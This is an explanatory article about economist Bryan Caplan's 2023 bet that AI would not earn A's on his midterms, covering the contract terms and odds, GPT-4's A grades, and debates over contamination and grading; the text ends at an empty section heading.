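# Bryan Caplan's 2023 Bet That AI Would Not Earn A's on His Economics Exams

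## The people, the occasion and the terms of the bet

In January 2023 the economist Bryan Caplan bet the AI researcher Matthew Barnett $500 that no AI would earn A's on at least five of six of Caplan's midterm exams by 30 January 2029. ChatGPT had just earned a D on one of Caplan's midterms. About two months later GPT-4, a newer model from the same company, earned an A on the same exam, and Caplan began to expect to lose.

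ChatGPT is a chatbot that the American company OpenAI released in late 2022. It runs on a large language model, a program that learns from a vast amount of text to predict how a passage continues, so it can answer questions in ordinary English. OpenAI released GPT-4, a more capable model, in March 2023.

### The bettors and the arbiter

Caplan is a professor of economics at George Mason University in Virginia. He writes the blog *Bet On It*, where he lists *The Myth of the Rational Voter*, *The Case Against Education* and *Labor Econ Versus the World* among his books. He keeps a public list of his bets, and he had never lost one before the exam bet.

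Caplan (2023), in *AI Bet!*, the post that contains the contract, introduced Barnett as a researcher of AI trends at Epoch AI, an organisation that collects data on how fast AI is advancing. In an earlier post, *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu had offered to bet against people who thought that extremely dangerous AI might be three to seven years away. Two people accepted, but by November 2022 Barnett thought he would probably lose, and he conceded on 16 March 2023. So when he challenged Caplan, he had recently learned that AI was advancing faster than he had expected.

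Alex Tabarrok, the third person involved, is also an economist at George Mason and a friend of Caplan's. He coined the maxim that a bet is a tax on bullshit, which Econlib (2013), an economics site Caplan then wrote for, endorsed. A remark he made about AI prompted the test that led to the exam bet, and the contract named him arbiter of the bet.

### From the D to the wager

In the last weeks of 2022, many of Caplan's friends were excited about ChatGPT. Tyler Cowen, another George Mason economist, repeatedly emailed him to praise it, and Tabarrok assured him that existing AIs could outperform most of their economics students. Caplan decided to check. As he recounted in *ChatGPT Takes My Midterm and Gets a D*, he predicted in December that the AI would earn a C-, the grade he normally gives students who repeat some relevant slogans but show little comprehension.

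Caplan gave ChatGPT his Fall 2022 Labor Economics midterm, for which he already had an answer key and a curve (a grading scale based on his students' scores). ChatGPT earned 31 points out of 100, a D. Caplan concluded that Tabarrok was wrong, at least for the time being, and that AI enthusiasts were probably picking the best output to share. He granted that his grading was not double-blind, but he trusted it more than the fan posts he had been reading.

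Barnett was surprised that Caplan was so unexcited by the same grade. He wrote in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A* that ten years earlier the best language models could seldom produce a coherent answer to an economics exam question, let alone a correct one. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had made a similar point to Caplan with the analogy of a chess-playing horse that people call unimpressive because it wins only three games in ten. Caplan replied that a D was impressive in some sense, but that he could not get excited about it for now.

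Nobody disputed the D. Barnett and Caplan disagreed about how much weight to give the progress the technology had already made. Barnett expected the improvement to continue, while Caplan started from the record of new technologies in general, at least 95 per cent of which he thought overpromise and underdeliver. Their disagreement was easy to turn into a bet because it led to different predictions about the same exams a few years later. Barnett proposed one, and Caplan accepted.

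### Why Caplan bets in public

Caplan bets for two main reasons. First, he argued in *The Silence of the Bets* that a bet is a very good way of finding out what people really think and which of them is right. Second, nobody has time to hear more than a fraction of the commentators who offer predictions, so listeners need some way to rank them by accuracy. In *What a Bet Shows*, he says the first step is to stop following pundits who refuse to bet money, and he compares them to self-proclaimed tennis champions who have never played a public match.

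Cowen has long disagreed. He feared that an obligation to bet would work as a tax on ideas, and he suggested that people's investment portfolios are their real bets. Caplan replied in *What Does the Betting Norm Tax?* that the norm taxes thinking out loud only when the thinker refuses to back down after constructive criticism. In his view, portfolios reveal opinions on only a narrow range of questions, all bundled together. He illustrated this in *Betting vs. the Nuclear Option* with a forecast about unemployment. Someone may be right about the future unemployment rate and still have no reason to buy or sell shares, because the market may already have taken that rate into account and share prices depend on many other things. A bet with one person who disagrees isolates the single disputed fact. By the same reasoning, someone who doubts that AI will pass economics exams learns much more from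 a bet with someone like Barnett than from the price of technology stocks.

Caplan sets out his rules for betting in what he calls the Bettor's Oath, which Metaculus reproduces in *The Bryan Caplan Collection* (2024), a set of forecasting questions about his wagers. He promises to bet on his words, refine them or recant when someone challenges them, and to assign probabilities whenever anybody asks. He will declare any reservations when he makes the bet. If he loses, he will "admit defeat, pay promptly, and hold my tongue", without protesting afterwards that he was really right. If he wins, he will not shame his opponent, because he thinks people who bet and lose have more honour than people who never bet. The oath ends with a joke in which he assigns a 3 per cent probability to something in it being wrong.

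Two of these promises apply directly to the exam bet. Caplan agreed to the exams, the marking and the deadline in January 2023, so he would break his word if he later objected that exams are a poor measure of ability. The oath also requires him to pay promptly once he loses, but not as soon as he thinks he will lose.

### Dates

- 9 January 2023: Caplan published ChatGPT's D.
- Later in January 2023: Barnett paid his $500, and Caplan published the terms.
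- March 2023: OpenAI released GPT-4. Barnett gave it the Fall 2022 midterm and marked the result an A. Caplan marked a separate set of GPT-4 answers, which his reader Collin Gray had obtained for him, and also arrived at an A, as he reported in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*.
- 3 April 2023: Caplan (2023), in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*, reported a second A, on an exam from a course he had never taught before.
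- 30 January 2029: the last day for the test that decides the bet.

### The contract

Under the first clause, by 30 January 2029 Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI that Barnett selects. These are the most recent as of the test date, so Caplan may not have written them yet when he made the bet, and they need not include the Fall 2022 midterm that drew attention in early 2023. A commenter on Bet On It wondered why Barnett had agreed to this, since professors may have had to change their exams by 2028 if he is right about AI. The commenter thought the six latest midterms as of 2023 would have been a safer choice, and also asked whether Barnett could train a model on Caplan's lectures and past midterms. The contract contains no rule against it.

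The AI may take each exam only once, so Barnett cannot run the same exam several times and submit the best attempt. This addresses Caplan's suspicion that enthusiasts show only the best output. In March, when Barnett tried GPT-4 on the Fall 2022 midterm, he followed this rule voluntarily, allowing one attempt per question and no hints.

Caplan marks the AI's answers himself, as he would a student's and on the same scale, and an A- counts as an A. An A began at 60 points out of 100 on the Fall 2022 midterm and at 50 out of 90 on the April exam, far below the 90 per cent that many readers will associate with an A. This curve gives Barnett some protection, because if Caplan wrote harder exams, his students' scores would fall and the cut-off for an A would fall with them. It gives him much less protection against questions that are hard for an AI but ordinary for a student who attended the lectures.

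Several readers of Bet On It worried about the grading. Some urged Caplan to mix the AI's exam in with his students' exams so that he would not know which one he was grading, but the contract does not require this. Another thought the AI would struggle for reasons unrelated to intelligence, since good grades depend on knowing which concepts the teacher stressed and how much detail he expects. This reader doubted that even Larry Summers, the Harvard economist and former Treasury Secretary, would get an A- on five of six George Mason economics exams without that context.

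The two men agreed that if Barnett suspects an exam was flawed or unfairly graded, he can appeal to Tabarrok or to another economist they both accept. The arbiter has final authority to exclude the exam and replace it with Caplan's most recent midterm before those already in the pool, but cannot raise a mark. Only Barnett can appeal, which makes sense because Caplan writes and grades the exams. The choice of arbiter also favours Barnett a little, since Caplan had set out to refute Tabarrok's high opinion of AI.

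If the arbiter excludes more than four exams in total, the bet is off and Barnett gets his $500 back. The bet could therefore involve up to ten midterms, the original six plus four replacements.

Under the last clause, Caplan's heirs keep the $500 if death or incapacity prevents either man from complying with the terms. The clause is lopsided, because Barnett loses his money even if Caplan dies. The two men chose a more neutral rule for their second bet, made in July 2023, on whether AI will bring explosive economic growth by 2043. Under the terms in Caplan (2023), *Explosive Growth Bet*, that bet is off if either of them dies before it resolves.

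### The prepayment and the odds

Barnett prepaid his $500, sending it to Caplan in January 2023, six years before the deadline. In an ordinary bet, the loser pays only after the outcome is known.

Caplan had made a prepaid bet before, but as the one who paid upfront. In a wager he announced in Caplan (2017), he paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who fears that AI will destroy humanity, in exchange for $200, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by 1 January 2030. Such a bet only works with prepayment, since a pessimist who turns out to be right cannot collect afterwards. If the world survives, Caplan explained in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, the optimist "gets his money back, plus more". The exam bet did not need prepayment for this reason, because both men expect the world to still exist in 2029, when they can settle it. Here prepayment spares Caplan the risk that Barnett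 might not pay, and gives Caplan the use of $500 for six years. Barnett has to trust Caplan to pay in 2029, with only Caplan's oath and reputation as security.

The contract is less clear about what Barnett receives if he wins. Caplan wrote that in that case he "owes Matthew $500", and that otherwise Barnett owes him $500. He did not say whether he would owe the $500 in addition to returning Barnett's stake. The table compares the two readings.

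| Outcome | Barnett collects, if a win returns the stake plus $500 | Barnett collects, if a win pays only $500 |
|---|---|---|
| Five or six A's | $1,000 (a gain of $500) | $500 (no gain) |
| Four A's or fewer | nothing (a loss of $500) | nothing (a loss of $500) |
| More than four exclusions | $500 (no gain) | $500 (no gain) |
| Death or incapacity | nothing (a loss of $500) | nothing (a loss of $500) |

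On the right-hand reading, Barnett could lose $500 but could not gain anything. Even if he had been certain that AI would pass, he would have done better to leave his money in a bank. Nobody would accept those terms, so the other reading must be right, and Barnett gets back his $500 plus $500 from Caplan if he wins. That reading also matches the Yudkowsky bet, in which the person who prepays gets double his stake if he wins.

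Barnett pays $500 and collects $1,000 if he wins, so he breaks even if his chance of winning is 50 per cent. This ignores interest and the possibility of cancellation, death or incapacity.

But Barnett gave up the use of his money for six years. At an assumed interest rate of 4 per cent a year, $500 grows to 500 × 1.04⁶, or about $633, by January 2029, so he needed about a 63 per cent chance of winning the $1,000 to break even. At 2 per cent interest the figure is 56 per cent, and at 5 per cent it is 67 per cent. If there were a 3 per cent chance that one of the two men would die or become incapacitated before the test, the death clause would raise the 63 per cent to 65. With 4 per cent interest on Barnett's money, Caplan came out ahead on average if his chance of winning was better than about 37 per cent.

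Caplan wrote in the contract that the terms "have been pre-adjusted to compensate Matthew for expected inflation", but he did not give the unadjusted figures. After the March A, he remarked that high inflation was eroding the real value of the repayment, and readers at Bet On It argued over how the two statements fit together. One thought the bet was inflation-proof and could not see why Caplan now said otherwise. Another took the contract to mean that the two men had allowed for inflation when they set the odds, so the final sum would not need correcting. Someone else objected that in that case the odds were not even, and that Caplan should have said so.

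The second reader's interpretation is the most plausible. The payment in 2029 is a fixed number of dollars, so inflation reduces what it will buy, and Barnett accepted that number knowing roughly how much inflation to expect. He bears the loss if inflation exceeds the expected rate. Nobody outside the negotiation can know how much the two men adjusted the odds for inflation, or what odds they would have agreed on otherwise.

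### Five A's out of six

Barnett wins the bet if an AI earns A's on at least five of six exams. People often describe the bet more simply, saying Caplan bet that no AI would get an A on his exam. He would have lost that bet in March 2023, and some of his readers told him at the time that he had lost. One advised him to pay up.

If an AI had an even chance of an A on each of the six exams, and the results were independent, it would get at least one A about 98 per cent of the time but the five or more that Barnett needs only about 11 per cent of the time. With an 80 per cent chance on each exam, it would win the bet for him about 66 per cent of the time, just above his break-even point at 4 per cent interest. Independence is an unrealistic assumption, since Caplan writes and marks all six exams and an AI that suits his style on one will probably suit it on the others. Even so, one A on one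 midterm left the outcome of the bet uncertain. Barnett himself, who had just given GPT-4 an A, wrote that he was not yet sure that current AI was good enough to win.

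## The D and the A on the same midterm

Caplan wrote the Fall 2022 midterm for Economics 321, his course on labour economics. It has eight questions and is worth 100 points. The first six questions are worth 10 points each. In each, students decide whether a claim is true or false, for 2 points, and explain why in two or three sentences, for up to 8. The last two questions are worth 20 points each and require answers of four to six sentences. Students may use diagrams.

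On Caplan's curve, 60 points or more is an A, 45 to 59 a B, 35 to 44 a C, 25 to 34 a D, and anything lower an F. A student who judged all six claims correctly but explained none of them would score 12 points and fail, so the grade depends almost entirely on the explanations.

ChatGPT scored 31, four points short of a C. In March 2023 Collin Gray and Barnett each gave the same exam to GPT-4, which produced different answers each time. Caplan gave Gray's set 73, which would have been the fourth-highest score in the class. Barnett graded his own set, trying to match Caplan's strictness, and gave it 66. Caplan had already published the exam and his suggested answers, but according to Aaronson's *On overexcitable children*, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on data from before their publication.

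| Question | Maximum | ChatGPT, marked by Caplan | GPT-4 (Gray's run), marked by Caplan | Gain from ChatGPT to Gray's run | GPT-4 (Barnett's run), marked by Barnett |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Blackouts and the demand for labour | 10 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 10 |
| 2. Krugman on productivity and jobs | 10 | 2 | 10 | 8 | 7 |
| 3. Licensing of car mechanics | 10 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4. Landsburg on open borders | 10 | 6 | 10 | 4 | 10 |
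| 5. Credit markets and education | 10 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 10 |
| 6. IQ and the return to education | 10 | 3 | 8 | 5 | 10 |
| 7. Inflation and the minimum wage | 20 | 6 | 17 | 11 | 8 |
| 8. Steel, meals and immigration | 20 | 7 | 15 | 8 | 9 |
| Total | 100 | 31 (D) | 73 (A) | 42 | 66 (A) |

### Licensing car mechanics

Suppose the government starts licensing car mechanics, but the licence does not improve their work. Will mechanics' wages definitely rise? Caplan's answer is yes.

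Wages depend on supply and demand. Licensing reduces the supply of mechanics, because some people who would have repaired cars cannot get a licence or do not bother. It doesn't change the quality of repairs, so drivers want as many as before at any given price. With fewer mechanics and the same demand, the price of a repair goes up, and so does the mechanic's wage.

In an invented example, customers want 1,600 − 20w hours of repair work a week at a wage of w dollars an hour, and mechanics offer 40w − 200 hours. The two amounts match at a wage of $30, with 1,000 hours of work. If licensing removes 300 hours of supply at every wage, mechanics offer only 40w − 500 hours, so the wage rises to $35 and employment falls to 900 hours. A licence that did improve quality would also increase demand, so wages would rise further.

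ChatGPT answered false and suggested that wages might fall if licensing increased the supply of mechanics. This gets the effect of a licence backwards, and Caplan gave the answer no points. In Gray's run, GPT-4 also answered false. It acknowledged that licensing can restrict supply but argued that customers may refuse to pay more for work of the same quality. A shortage of mechanics is enough to raise the price of a repair, even if customers don't value it more. Caplan gave this answer 3 points. In Barnett's run, GPT-4 made the same mistake and added that competition among the existing mechanics could hold wages down. Barnett gave that answer 2 points.

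Some readers of both blogs thought the question was partly at fault because "definitely" is a very strong word. A licence that is easy to get may not reduce the number of mechanics. GPT-4's answer in Barnett's run mentioned this possibility. One reader reported that GPT-4 answered correctly, and for the right reasons, when "definitely" was changed to "almost certainly".

The question also leaves open whether licensing lowers quality, since Caplan specified only that it fails to raise quality. He assumed when marking that it does not lower it, but in his lecture notes for the course, under *Labor Market Regulation and Labor Unions*, he tells students that the average study finds that licensing has a moderately negative effect on quality. If drivers noticed worse repairs, demand would fall along with supply, and wages could rise or fall. GPT-4's argument about customers is still wrong on any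 reading of the question.

### Inflation and the minimum wage

Caplan asked what had happened to the real minimum wage from 2019 to 2022, and what would eventually happen to low-skilled workers if high inflation continued and the federal government did not raise the minimum. The real minimum wage is what the legal minimum will buy, so it falls when prices rise and the legal minimum stays the same.

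In his notes, Caplan uses the example of a market wage of $10 and a legal minimum of $15. At $15, more people want jobs than employers are willing to hire, and the difference is unemployment. If all prices, including the market wage, rise by half while the legal minimum stays at $15, the market wage is also $15 and the minimum no longer keeps anyone out of work. Workers who had jobs at the minimum are worse off, because their $15 buys a third less. Low-skilled people who could not find work are better off, and so are employers, investors, consumers and anyone who needs a first job to learn a trade.

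ChatGPT began by referring to a diagram "above" that it had not drawn, but Caplan did not deduct points for this. He gave the answer 6 points out of 20 for correctly stating that inflation reduces the real minimum wage. ChatGPT then wrote that demand for low-skilled labour would fall and that these workers might lose their jobs to cheaper labour. This is backwards, because employers hire more people when hiring becomes cheaper.

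GPT-4 came close to full marks in Gray's run. It described the diagram in words, with the minimum wage as a horizontal line above the point where supply and demand meet. It also explained that low-skilled workers' pay would buy less but more of them might find jobs. Caplan took off 3 points because GPT-4 wrote that the demand for labour might increase. In economics, demand is the relationship between the wage and the number of workers that employers want. A lower minimum wage moves employers to a different point on that relationship without changing it, so only the *quantity* demanded rises. Caplan nearly took off 2 more points because GPT-4 had not mentioned employers and investors, but then he realised that he had not asked about them.

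### Steel and meals

For the last question Caplan supplied the hourly output of American and Mexican workers in an economy with two goods.

| | Steel per hour | Meals per hour |
|---|---|---|
| American worker | 7 | 3 |
| Mexican worker | 1 | 2 |

He asked for a simple example of how Mexican immigration effectively makes American workers more productive, and why this is important.

Americans produce more of both goods per hour, which economists call an absolute advantage. Even so, they do better if they leave the cooking to others. An American worker gives up 7/3, or about 2.3, units of steel for each meal he makes, while a Mexican worker gives up only half a unit. The Mexican worker therefore has a comparative advantage in meals, which means that he gives up less steel to make one. By the same calculation, the American has a comparative advantage in steel.

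In Caplan's suggested answer, one meal trades for one unit of steel. An American who spends an hour on each good ends up with 7 units of steel and 3 meals. If he makes steel for both hours, he can trade 3 of his 14 units for 3 meals and keep 11, a gain of 4 units. A Mexican who spends an hour on each good ends up with 1 unit of steel and 2 meals. If he cooks for both hours, he can trade 1 of his 4 meals for a unit of steel and keep 3, a gain of one meal.

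Immigration matters here because services make up about 80 per cent of employment in modern economies, and most of them, such as cooking in a restaurant, require the worker to be present. Free trade in goods alone therefore leaves most of the potential gains unrealized.

ChatGPT wrote that Americans have a comparative advantage in steel because they make 7 units an hour and Mexicans make 1. The conclusion is correct, but that reason shows absolute advantage. By the same reasoning, Americans would also have a comparative advantage in meals, since they make 3 an hour and Mexicans make 2, but nobody can have a comparative advantage in both goods. ChatGPT also gave no numerical example of a gain, and Caplan gave the answer 7 points out of 20.

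In Gray's run GPT-4 did provide an example. If each worker splits an hour evenly between the two goods, together they make 4 units of steel and 2.5 meals. If each specialises, they make 7 units of steel and 2 meals. Caplan took off 5 points, all because GPT-4 did not mention that services make up most jobs and that most services cannot cross borders without immigration.

He could have taken off more points. GPT-4 also wrote that Mexican workers are more productive at making meals, which is false and close to the confusion for which he had criticised ChatGPT. The example is flawed too. Specialising produces more steel but half a meal less, so it shows a gain only if we know that the extra steel is worth more than the lost half meal. The example would have worked if the American had cooked for ten minutes of the hour and made steel for the other fifty, because the pair would then have produced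 about 5.8 units of steel and the same 2.5 meals as before specialising.

### Where the 42 points came from

GPT-4 gained 23 points over ChatGPT on the six true-or-false questions and 19 on the two short answers. ChatGPT judged two of the six claims correctly, fewer than the three expected from random guessing, and GPT-4 judged four correctly in Gray's run. Those two extra correct judgments accounted for only 4 of the 42 points gained. The other 38 came from better explanations.

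GPT-4 improved most over ChatGPT on the minimum wage question, where it gained 11 points. It gained 8 on the question about the economist Paul Krugman. Caplan had claimed that Krugman regards job losses from rising productivity as a market failure that justifies regulation. ChatGPT agreed, while GPT-4 answered that Krugman holds no such view. GPT-4 gained 4 points on the question about the economist Steven Landsburg, who argued that open borders are good even if one ignores the people who benefit most, the immigrants themselves. The gain was smaller because ChatGPT had already correctly identified immigrants as the people who benefit most.

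These two questions test knowledge of what a particular author wrote, which gives a model trained on so much text an advantage over a student. One reader of Caplan's blog adjusted for this by replacing both scores of 10 with GPT-4's average on the other four true-or-false questions. The new total was 63.5, still an A.

Scores improved least on the questions about blackouts, licensing and credit markets, by 6 points in total. GPT-4 earned 13 out of 30 on these three and 60 out of 70 on the other five. All three require following an effect through a market to a result that is not obvious. Blackouts, for example, make workers less productive, so the demand for labour falls across the economy. But an industry's workers can still benefit if its customers keep buying at higher prices, because the price of the workers' product then rises by more than their output falls. GPT-4 correctly described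 the fall in demand but missed this benefit, suggesting instead that some workers might enjoy shorter hours.

### The two GPT-4 runs

Barnett and Caplan gave totals only 7 points apart, but their marks differed far more on individual questions. Barnett's set scored 8 points higher than Gray's on the true-or-false questions and 15 points lower on the short answers. Some of the difference came from the answers and some from the marking, but nobody can say exactly how much came from each because neither man marked the other's set.

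The answers differ most clearly on the credit-market question. Caplan claimed that evidence of severe credit market imperfections would make a typical selfish person more eager to stay in education, while evidence of severe externalities would not. Credit market imperfections are failures of lending. In education they arise because a bank can repossess a house but not what a graduate has learned, so some students who would profit from a degree cannot borrow to pay for it. Because fewer people invest in education than would profit from it, those who do invest earn a higher return than they would elsewhere, which is a reason to stay in education. Externalities are effects on other people, which a selfish student ignores.

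In Gray's run, GPT-4 answered false, because loans would be harder to get and education would therefore cost more. Caplan gave it 4 points. He explained that the student already knows how hard it is for him personally to pay for education, so he learns from the evidence only about the system as a whole, and therefore about the return. Caplan did not state this assumption in the question, and without it GPT-4's answer is reasonable. In Barnett's run, GPT-4 answered true, citing the higher return, and Barnett awarded all 10 points.

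The same model can give opposite answers because it produces text one word at a time, usually with some chance in the choice of each word. The format of the exam may make this worse. The model gives its verdict before its reasons, so the reasoning cannot correct the verdict. Some readers of Caplan's blog suggested asking for the explanation first. ChatGPT's answers on credit markets and on IQ support this suggestion, since each gave the wrong verdict and then an explanation that pointed at least partly towards the right one.

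Caplan and Barnett marked the steel-and-meals question differently. Both runs of GPT-4 used the same example with the same totals, and the answer Barnett marked did not contain the false statement about Mexican workers' productivity. Yet Barnett gave it 9 points, while Caplan gave his run's answer 15. Caplan was also more generous about Krugman. He had criticised ChatGPT for not mentioning that other sectors take on more workers, but gave GPT-4 full marks for an answer with the same omission. In Barnett's run, GPT-4 did mention new jobs elsewhere, but Barnett took off 3 points because it left out the overall gain in living standards. Barnett was probably more generous on blackouts, where he gave full marks to an answer that named repair workers as beneficiaries but did not explain why an industry's workers can gain when their own productivity falls.

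Caplan, who stood to lose money if AI did well, gave GPT-4 a higher total than Barnett, who stood to gain. This makes it hard to attribute the A to a biased marker, although Barnett's total is only slightly above the cutoff for an A. If GPT-4 had given the credit markets answer from Gray's run and received the same 4 points, Barnett's total would have been exactly 60, the lowest A on the curve.

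## Whether the A showed an understanding of economics

Caplan gives a C- to students who merely repeat slogans, so GPT-4's A should mean that it could apply economics to unfamiliar questions. Many of his readers doubted this. Some suspected that GPT-4 had already seen the answers, while others attributed the A to Caplan's marking or the kind of question he asks.

### Whether GPT-4 had seen the answers

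A language model may be able to repeat a test's answers if its training data contained them, a problem researchers call training-data contamination. Caplan had posted the Fall 2022 midterm and his answers online in January 2023. When GPT-4 earned an A in March, he thought the most natural explanation was that his post had entered the new training data. Knowledgeable friends assured him that it had not.

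A reader of Bet On It quoted an experiment that tested GPT-4 on problems from Codeforces, a site that runs programming contests. GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems published before 5 September 2021, but none published after 12 September. Given only a problem's title, it could also produce a link to the contest the problem came from, although it had no internet access. GPT-4 had therefore memorised some test material. But the sudden drop suggests that little of its training data dated from after September 2021, sixteen months before Caplan posted his answers.

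Caplan wanted a check that did not depend on OpenAI's account of its data. He had just written a midterm for Economics 309, his new course on economic problems and public policies, so there were no earlier exams for GPT-4 to have learned from. Collin Gray gave GPT-4 the questions as the students saw them, with no special prompting. The six questions were worth 15 points each, and 50 of the 90 points earned an A. GPT-4 scored 74, the highest mark in the class. Caplan called it "the real deal" and compared himself to the apostle Thomas, who would not believe in the resurrection until he had touched Jesus's wounds.

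GPT-4 earned full marks on the first question, which has a single correct answer. In the question, a pandemic will destroy 1,000,000 life-years if the government does nothing and 200,000 if it acts decisively, but decisive action lowers everyone's quality of life by 1 per cent for a year. Students had to say how large the population must be for the harm from acting to exceed the benefit. Acting saves 800,000 life-years and does harm equivalent to losing 0.01 of a life-year per person, so the harm equals the benefit at 800,000 ÷ 0.01, or 80 million people.

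After Caplan published the exam, a reader made up a variant in which banning a harmful technology saves 732 life-years and lowers quality of life by 10 per cent. The correct answer is 7,320 people. Microsoft's Bing Chat, which the reader believed ran on GPT-4, got it wrong, but Gray reported on Bet On It that GPT-4 itself got it right by the same steps as before. Because the question was new, GPT-4 could not have copied the answer.

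A model can also find the answers online without having trained on them. When the reader gave Bing Chat the original question, one of its modes found Caplan's post, including the answer of 80 million, but still did its own calculation and got it wrong. A better model could have used the published answer. The exam bet will therefore be a more reliable test if Caplan keeps his answer keys offline until the AI has taken the exams.

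The Economics 309 result makes it very unlikely that GPT-4 earned its A by reciting Caplan's answer key, but it does not show that the material was new to GPT-4. One reader who had never been Caplan's student more or less remembered virtually all the Fall 2022 questions in some form, and pointed out that the web has a lot of basic economics. One Economics 309 question asked about an essay in Caplan's book *Labor Econ Versus the World*. Students prepare from similar material, so learning from it would not be cheating, but it would make the A weaker evidence of how GPT-4 would handle an unfamiliar problem.

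### Whether Caplan's opinions decided the marks

Caplan admitted that readers could suspect him of bias against AI, but such a bias would have made an A harder to earn. Readers raised a better objection, that his questions were politically loaded and rewarded students for repeating his beliefs.

Their best example was a question about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone regardless of need. Caplan asked whether an effective altruist, someone who tries to do as much good as possible with charitable money, should fund such a scheme or an experiment with one. He answered that the scheme makes no sense because it is almost completely untargeted, but that an experiment might persuade people that it is foolish. GPT-4 answered that targeted programmes would probably do more good, and that an experiment could produce useful evidence.

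Caplan gave this answer 10 points out of 15. He said GPT-4 had understated how badly the scheme fails by the standards of effective altruism and had missed the real point of an experiment, which was to convince believers that they were wrong. The first criticism is ordinary economics. But one reader objected that, with the second, Caplan was taking off points for disagreeing with his politics. The reader was right, because someone who does not yet know whether a basic income works has a good reason to run an experiment.

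Caplan also took 4 points off GPT-4's answer on occupational licensing, partly because it did not mention that licensing reduces quality. GPT-4 had written that the balance of costs and benefits varies by profession. These two answers earned the lowest marks on the exam, and full marks on both would have raised the total to 83, so Caplan's opinions probably lowered GPT-4's score. One reader wondered whether future AIs would do well by flattering their graders, but GPT-4 did little of that on this exam. Even on the question about Caplan's essay, it wrote that whether he was right depended on one's perspective.

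Other economists would also have disagreed about some of the marks. When Cowen challenged people to stump o1, a later OpenAI model, a writer at Econlib criticised its answer about the velocity of money, the number of times a year that the average dollar changes hands. The writer conceded that many textbooks say velocity used to be stable, and thought o1 had probably learned this from them. A grader who agreed with those textbooks would have given the answer a better mark.

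Graders agree more easily when a question has one checkable answer. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a field experiment in which 38 models took a graduate economics exam, counted a response as correct if its final answer matched a verified one. A second AI judge re-marked 2,750 responses and agreed with the first on 97.6 per cent of them. By contrast, Caplan and Barnett's marks for two very similar answers about steel and meals differed by 6 points out of 20.

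Blind marking would at least remove any prejudice for or against AI. Stanford (2026) reported a study in which law professors wrote and answered 40 questions that contract law students might ask, then rated human and AI answers without knowing which were which. The AI systems did about as well as the best human instructor. The professors flagged 3.5 per cent of the AI answers as harmful to learning, and 12 per cent of their colleagues'. These were not exam answers, but the result gives no reason to think that blind marking would have kept GPT-4 from getting an A.

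### Whether the questions rewarded memory

On the Fall 2022 midterm, GPT-4 still earned an A when a reader discounted its perfect scores on the two questions about what a named author had said. But the adjusted total of 63.5 is only 3.5 points above the cut-off, and a slightly stricter grader could have removed that margin. The cut-off is also based on how students did on the full exam, and it might be higher or lower without those two questions.

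The same adjustment makes almost no difference on the Economics 309 midterm. Three of its six questions ask about the views or findings of Caplan or other named researchers. GPT-4 earned 38 of 45 points on those and 36 of 45 on the rest, so replacing its scores on the recall questions with its average on the others lowers the total only from 74 to 72. Recall therefore helped on the first exam but contributed very little to the second A.

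### An exam GPT-4 failed and a test ChatGPT aced

In early April 2023, Steven Landsburg, whose views on immigration GPT-4 had reported correctly, gave ChatGPT nine questions from the final exams of his intermediate economics course at the University of Rochester. It scored zero, he wrote in *ChatGPT fails economics*, a post on his blog, The Big Questions. A reader with a subscription then submitted the questions to GPT-4, which scored 4 out of 90, according to a later post, *GPT-4 Fails Economics* (2023). Landsburg's median student earns about 75 per cent.

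One question concerns apples sold by a monopolist and pears sold by a competitive industry at the same price. A shopper who likes both equally and cares about social gain must choose one. GPT-4 chose the pear, explaining correctly that competitive markets are efficient and monopolies produce too little. The right answer is the apple, because a monopoly's underproduction is a reason to buy more from it. Competition pushes the price of a pear down to the cost of growing one more, while a monopolist charges more than it costs to grow another apple. If both fruits sell for $2, the pear uses up $2 worth of resources and the apple perhaps only $1.20, so buying the apple leaves society 80 cents better off.

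Landsburg's marking was strict, and his questions had flaws. He gave no credit for calculations that students should have mastered before the course. He acknowledged in the comments on The Big Questions that he had accidentally left out a line saying that all customers of an amusement park were identical, and he also made an arithmetic mistake in his answer key. One commenter thought that many economists with PhDs would fail the question about free coffee for people waiting in a queue, because it takes some insight to see that the coffee will lengthen the queue. More generous marking would have raised GPT-4's score, but it would still have failed, since it missed the main point of nearly every question.

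Another commenter got the correct answer about the apple twice in a row by telling GPT-4 to consider only this particular purchase and to calculate step by step. Landsburg suspected that GPT-4 had found his blog post, but the commenter said that it had no web access and that the last two sentences of the prompt made the difference. Those sentences also warned GPT-4 not to generalise about market structures, which gave away much of the trick. GPT-4 could produce the right argument when prompted towards it, but it first responded with the textbook lesson.

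Tabarrok found the same pattern a year later with Claude 3 Opus, then a leading model. In Marginal Revolution's *Claude 3 Opus Also Fails Steve Landsburg’s Economics Exam* (2024), he reported that when he swapped the fruits, Claude again recommended the one from the competitive industry. It reached the right answer only after several rounds of leading questions, which he noted are not much use to someone who does not already know the answer. Despite his earlier optimism about AI, Tabarrok concluded that these models were less suited to economic reasoning than to medical diagnosis, legal reasoning or coding.

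Even the older ChatGPT did very well on a standardised test. Geerling, Mateer and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT has Aced the Test of Understanding in College Economics*, gave it both versions of a multiple-choice test that American colleges have used for more than 50 years. It answered 19 of 30 questions correctly in microeconomics and 26 of 30 in macroeconomics, which put it in the 91st and 99th percentiles of students who had just finished an introductory course.

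| Exam | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan, Fall 2022 midterm | 31% | 73% | A from 60% |
| Caplan, Economics 309 | – | 82% | A from 56% |
| Landsburg's nine questions | 0% | 4% | median about 75% |
| Standardised test, microeconomics | 63% | – | average 43% |
| Standardised test, macroeconomics | 87% | – | average 47% |

The percentiles make ChatGPT look better than its raw scores do. It got more than a third of the microeconomics questions wrong but still beat most students, who answer only about 13 of the 30 correctly at the end of the course, up from about 9 at the start. The format also helped, because a model earns full marks on a multiple-choice test for choosing the right option, whereas Caplan gives most of his marks for the explanation.

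Landsburg's questions are hard for a different reason. Tabarrok noted that the textbook answer is almost certainly wrong, because the questions test whether the student knows when the textbook lesson applies. A model that has learned the usual lesson very well will therefore do badly. Caplan's midterms fall between the two extremes. Most of his questions reward a clear explanation of a standard argument. A few, such as the one on car mechanics, are closer to Landsburg's, and GPT-4 did worst on those. It had learned a lot of economics but could not yet reliably tell which part applied to a tricky question.

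### Professors' exams in 2025 and 2026

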